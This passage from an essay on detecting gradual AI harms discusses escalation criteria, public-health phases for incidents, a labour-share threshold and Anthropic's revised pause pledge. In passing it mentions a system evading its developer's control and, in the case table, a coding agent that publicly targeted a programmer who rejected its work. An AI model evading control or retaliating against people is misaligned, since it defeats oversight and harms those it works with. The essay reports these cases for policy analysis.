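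As with leaded petrol, waiting for proof is risky, because employers may have reorganized around having fewer beginners by the time the evidence is conclusive. Economists could learn more by comparing companies that adopt AI with similar companies that do not, but because companies choose whether to adopt it, the two groups may differ in other ways. Governments knew which product to restrict when they acted on CFCs, but with AI they would have to decide which uses to limit, and in which occupations, to fix a problem that AI may not have caused.

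They could also help young people whatever the cause. A subsidy for first jobs or training would be useful under any of the explanations. It would ease the harm without settling the dispute, but it would also reduce the pressure to find out whether employers need fewer people. The political response in 2026 was mainly to rogue agents and data centres.

### Adding up small incidents

Another way to raise an alarm without a disaster is to agree beforehand how much accumulated harm should trigger it. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it is in scope. A few dangerous types of incident, such as a system evading its developer's control, lead to immediate escalation.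 For the rest, the assessor considers related incidents, the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether the harm is irreversible and whether the incident was a near miss. The result is escalation, a lesser alert or no action.

The criterion on related incidents deals with accumulation. The assessor treats several small incidents as one if they happened within a set period and have a common root cause, such as a shared model, similar behaviour in different models, or the same adversary. The assessor then rates their combined harm on a five-level scale, where level 4, "severe", is enough for escalation. European financial regulation has a similar rule, under which banks add up related computer failures over a rolling six months.

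Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualized images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
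| Russian military intelligence spread fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for chatbots to learn from | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | No action |
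| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |

The Grok and ChatGPT cases are the most relevant to gradual threats. No single image or conversation would have justified an international response, but together they did. The last case shows that the criteria can be too narrow, because they cover only harm that AI helped to cause and leave out a company that may have seen a warning and failed to pass it on.

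Classifying a known case is also much easier than finding it. Assessors could count the ChatGPT users only because OpenAI had published an estimate. The Russian fake news campaign produced no signal in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered it. A company can reliably match incidents that involve its own model, but only a central body with data from many companies could spot the same problem across all of them. The test was small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different verdicts.

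Existing law mostly does not add up harm across separate incidents. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. They list counting the harm that one model causes across many people as an unsolved problem.

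Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to catch this way, because it might not produce small incidents to add up. Gomez and colleagues propose a more suitable approach to harms that are always present. Developers would track how common a harmful condition is, and report when it rose above an agreed baseline or kept rising for a set period. Regulators would have to set that baseline first. Otherwise each company would choose its own, which could already include much of the harm.

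### Six phases borrowed from public health

Health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, so they divide an epidemic into phases and match their measures to the phase. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) adapts this method to AI.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
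| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents increase faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is steady and high, and controls have not reduced it |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but are less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work and incidents are infrequent and mild |

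The phases depend on the number of incidents divided by how much people use the technology. Without usage data, nobody can tell whether a technology is becoming more dangerous or only more common.

Self-driving cars in California provided a good test because companies must report collisions and mileage to the state. Abraham and colleagues sorted months into phases twice, once from these records and once from a public database built largely on news stories. The two versions agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. News coverage alone was therefore almost useless for identifying the phase. Someone relying on it would mostly be measuring what journalists found interesting, which is the problem indicators are supposed to solve.

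Abraham and colleagues studied the risk from deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, they found that the risk was low for five years, rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months of data. It did not reach their threshold for an outbreak in any of those months. The raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023. These findings suggest that a harm can become a permanent part of life without ever having an alarming month, although the estimate uses the popularity of software projects as a rough substitute for the number of people making deepfakes.

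The label can also depend on judgement. Under the full six-phase rules, deepfakes after March 2022 count as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that anyone had reduced the risk at a structural level. If a phase triggered new regulation, companies would have strong reason to dispute such a choice.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should declare the phase, using statistics as one input, which would give a gradual change a date. Something similar happened early in 2026, when the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. This shows that an expert declaration can attract attention, though a headline falls far short of mobilization.

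A correct diagnosis helps only if someone can act on it. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests at once, and regulators knew which few companies ran such cars. But nobody can recall deepfake software once thousands of anonymous people have copied it.

### A worked threshold for human influence

Labour's share of national income could serve as an indicator of how much the economy depends on people. Suppose a government takes 60 per cent, roughly the long-run level in the United States, as a permanent baseline. It agrees to act if the average of the latest three years falls more than a tenth below that, to under 54 per cent:

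(*L*ₜ + *L*ₜ₋₁ + *L*ₜ₋₂)/3 < 0.9 × 60 = 54

Here *L*ₜ is labour's share in year *t*. Averaging over three years prevents a single bad year from setting off the alarm. Recording the trend as a series of yes-or-no results should make it easier to notice, as it did with frozen lakes. The scenarios below are invented to show how the rule would work.

| Scenario | Three-year average | Result |
|---|---|---|
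| The share halves over 10 years | 52.3 in year 3 | Trips in year 3 |
| The share halves over 30 years | 53.5 in year 6 | Trips in year 6 |
| The share falls by 1 per cent of its level each year | 53.7 in year 12 | Trips in year 12 |
| The share drops to 52 for one year and recovers | 57.3 at the lowest | Does not trip |
| Officials keep their jobs but approve whatever AI recommends | 60 | Does not trip |
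| A few AI executives earn what thousands of workers used to earn | About 60 | Does not trip |
| Higher rents move income from workers to landlords | Below 54 | Trips, though AI is not the cause |

In the third scenario, the rule trips mainly because its baseline is fixed. A rule that compared each year with five years earlier would show a loss of only 4.9 per cent every time and would never trip.

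The fifth and sixth scenarios are more worrying. Labour's share of income measures what people earn, and people can keep earning while making fewer and fewer decisions. It also counts a chief executive's salary as labour income. The rule can raise a false alarm too. If citizens owned the AI companies and lived on the profits, labour's share would collapse even if people kept their influence.

The present gap in young people's employment would not trigger the rule either. In the payroll sample, the two most exposed fifths accounted for about 57 per cent of jobs for people aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of all workers. A fall of 11 per cent in those jobs is at most 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6 per cent of total employment. Even if none of the people affected had found other work and all had earned average pay, labour's share would have fallen by less than half a percentage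 point.

A government would therefore need other measures too, such as how many beginners employers hire and how often officials reject an AI system's recommendation. Some of these figures should come from individual organizations, as the antibiotic figures came from individual Danish and Dutch farms, because a national average gives no employer a reason to change.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

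Those who set a threshold also have to keep to it when acting on it would hurt their interests. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. In February 2026 it revised the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, the company does not expect to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

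Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without yes-or-no thresholds, danger could build up slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

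Anthropic's argument has some force, because a company that stops alone bears the whole loss, and its competitors may gain most of what it gives up. But competition was already predictable in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little if it applies only when the company would not lose much by pausing. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, judged whether it had been met, and could change it without anyone else's consent.

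Anthropic had dropped the general pledge, but it still paused some work after the break-ins the following summer, as did OpenAI, which complicates the criticism. However, a company that responds only to incidents will not respond to gradual change.

A threshold is harder to abandon when it also binds competitors, because a company that keeps to it then loses less. The trade ban in the ozone treaty had the same effect for countries. Automatic consequences also help, as under Denmark's yellow card scheme, because officials do not have to win a new political argument each time. Precise wording matters too. Gomez and colleagues found that legal phrases such as "an infringement of fundamental rights" are hard to test under time pressure, which makes it easier to deny that anyone has crossed the threshold.

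Legislators can still repeal a threshold set in law, and the European Commission is already trying to loosen the GDPR, but they usually have to act in public, where opponents can object. It also matters who measures the indicators. Stanford plans to update its figures on young workers every month, and national statistics offices already calculate labour's share of income, so an AI company could not remove either indicator by revising its own policy.
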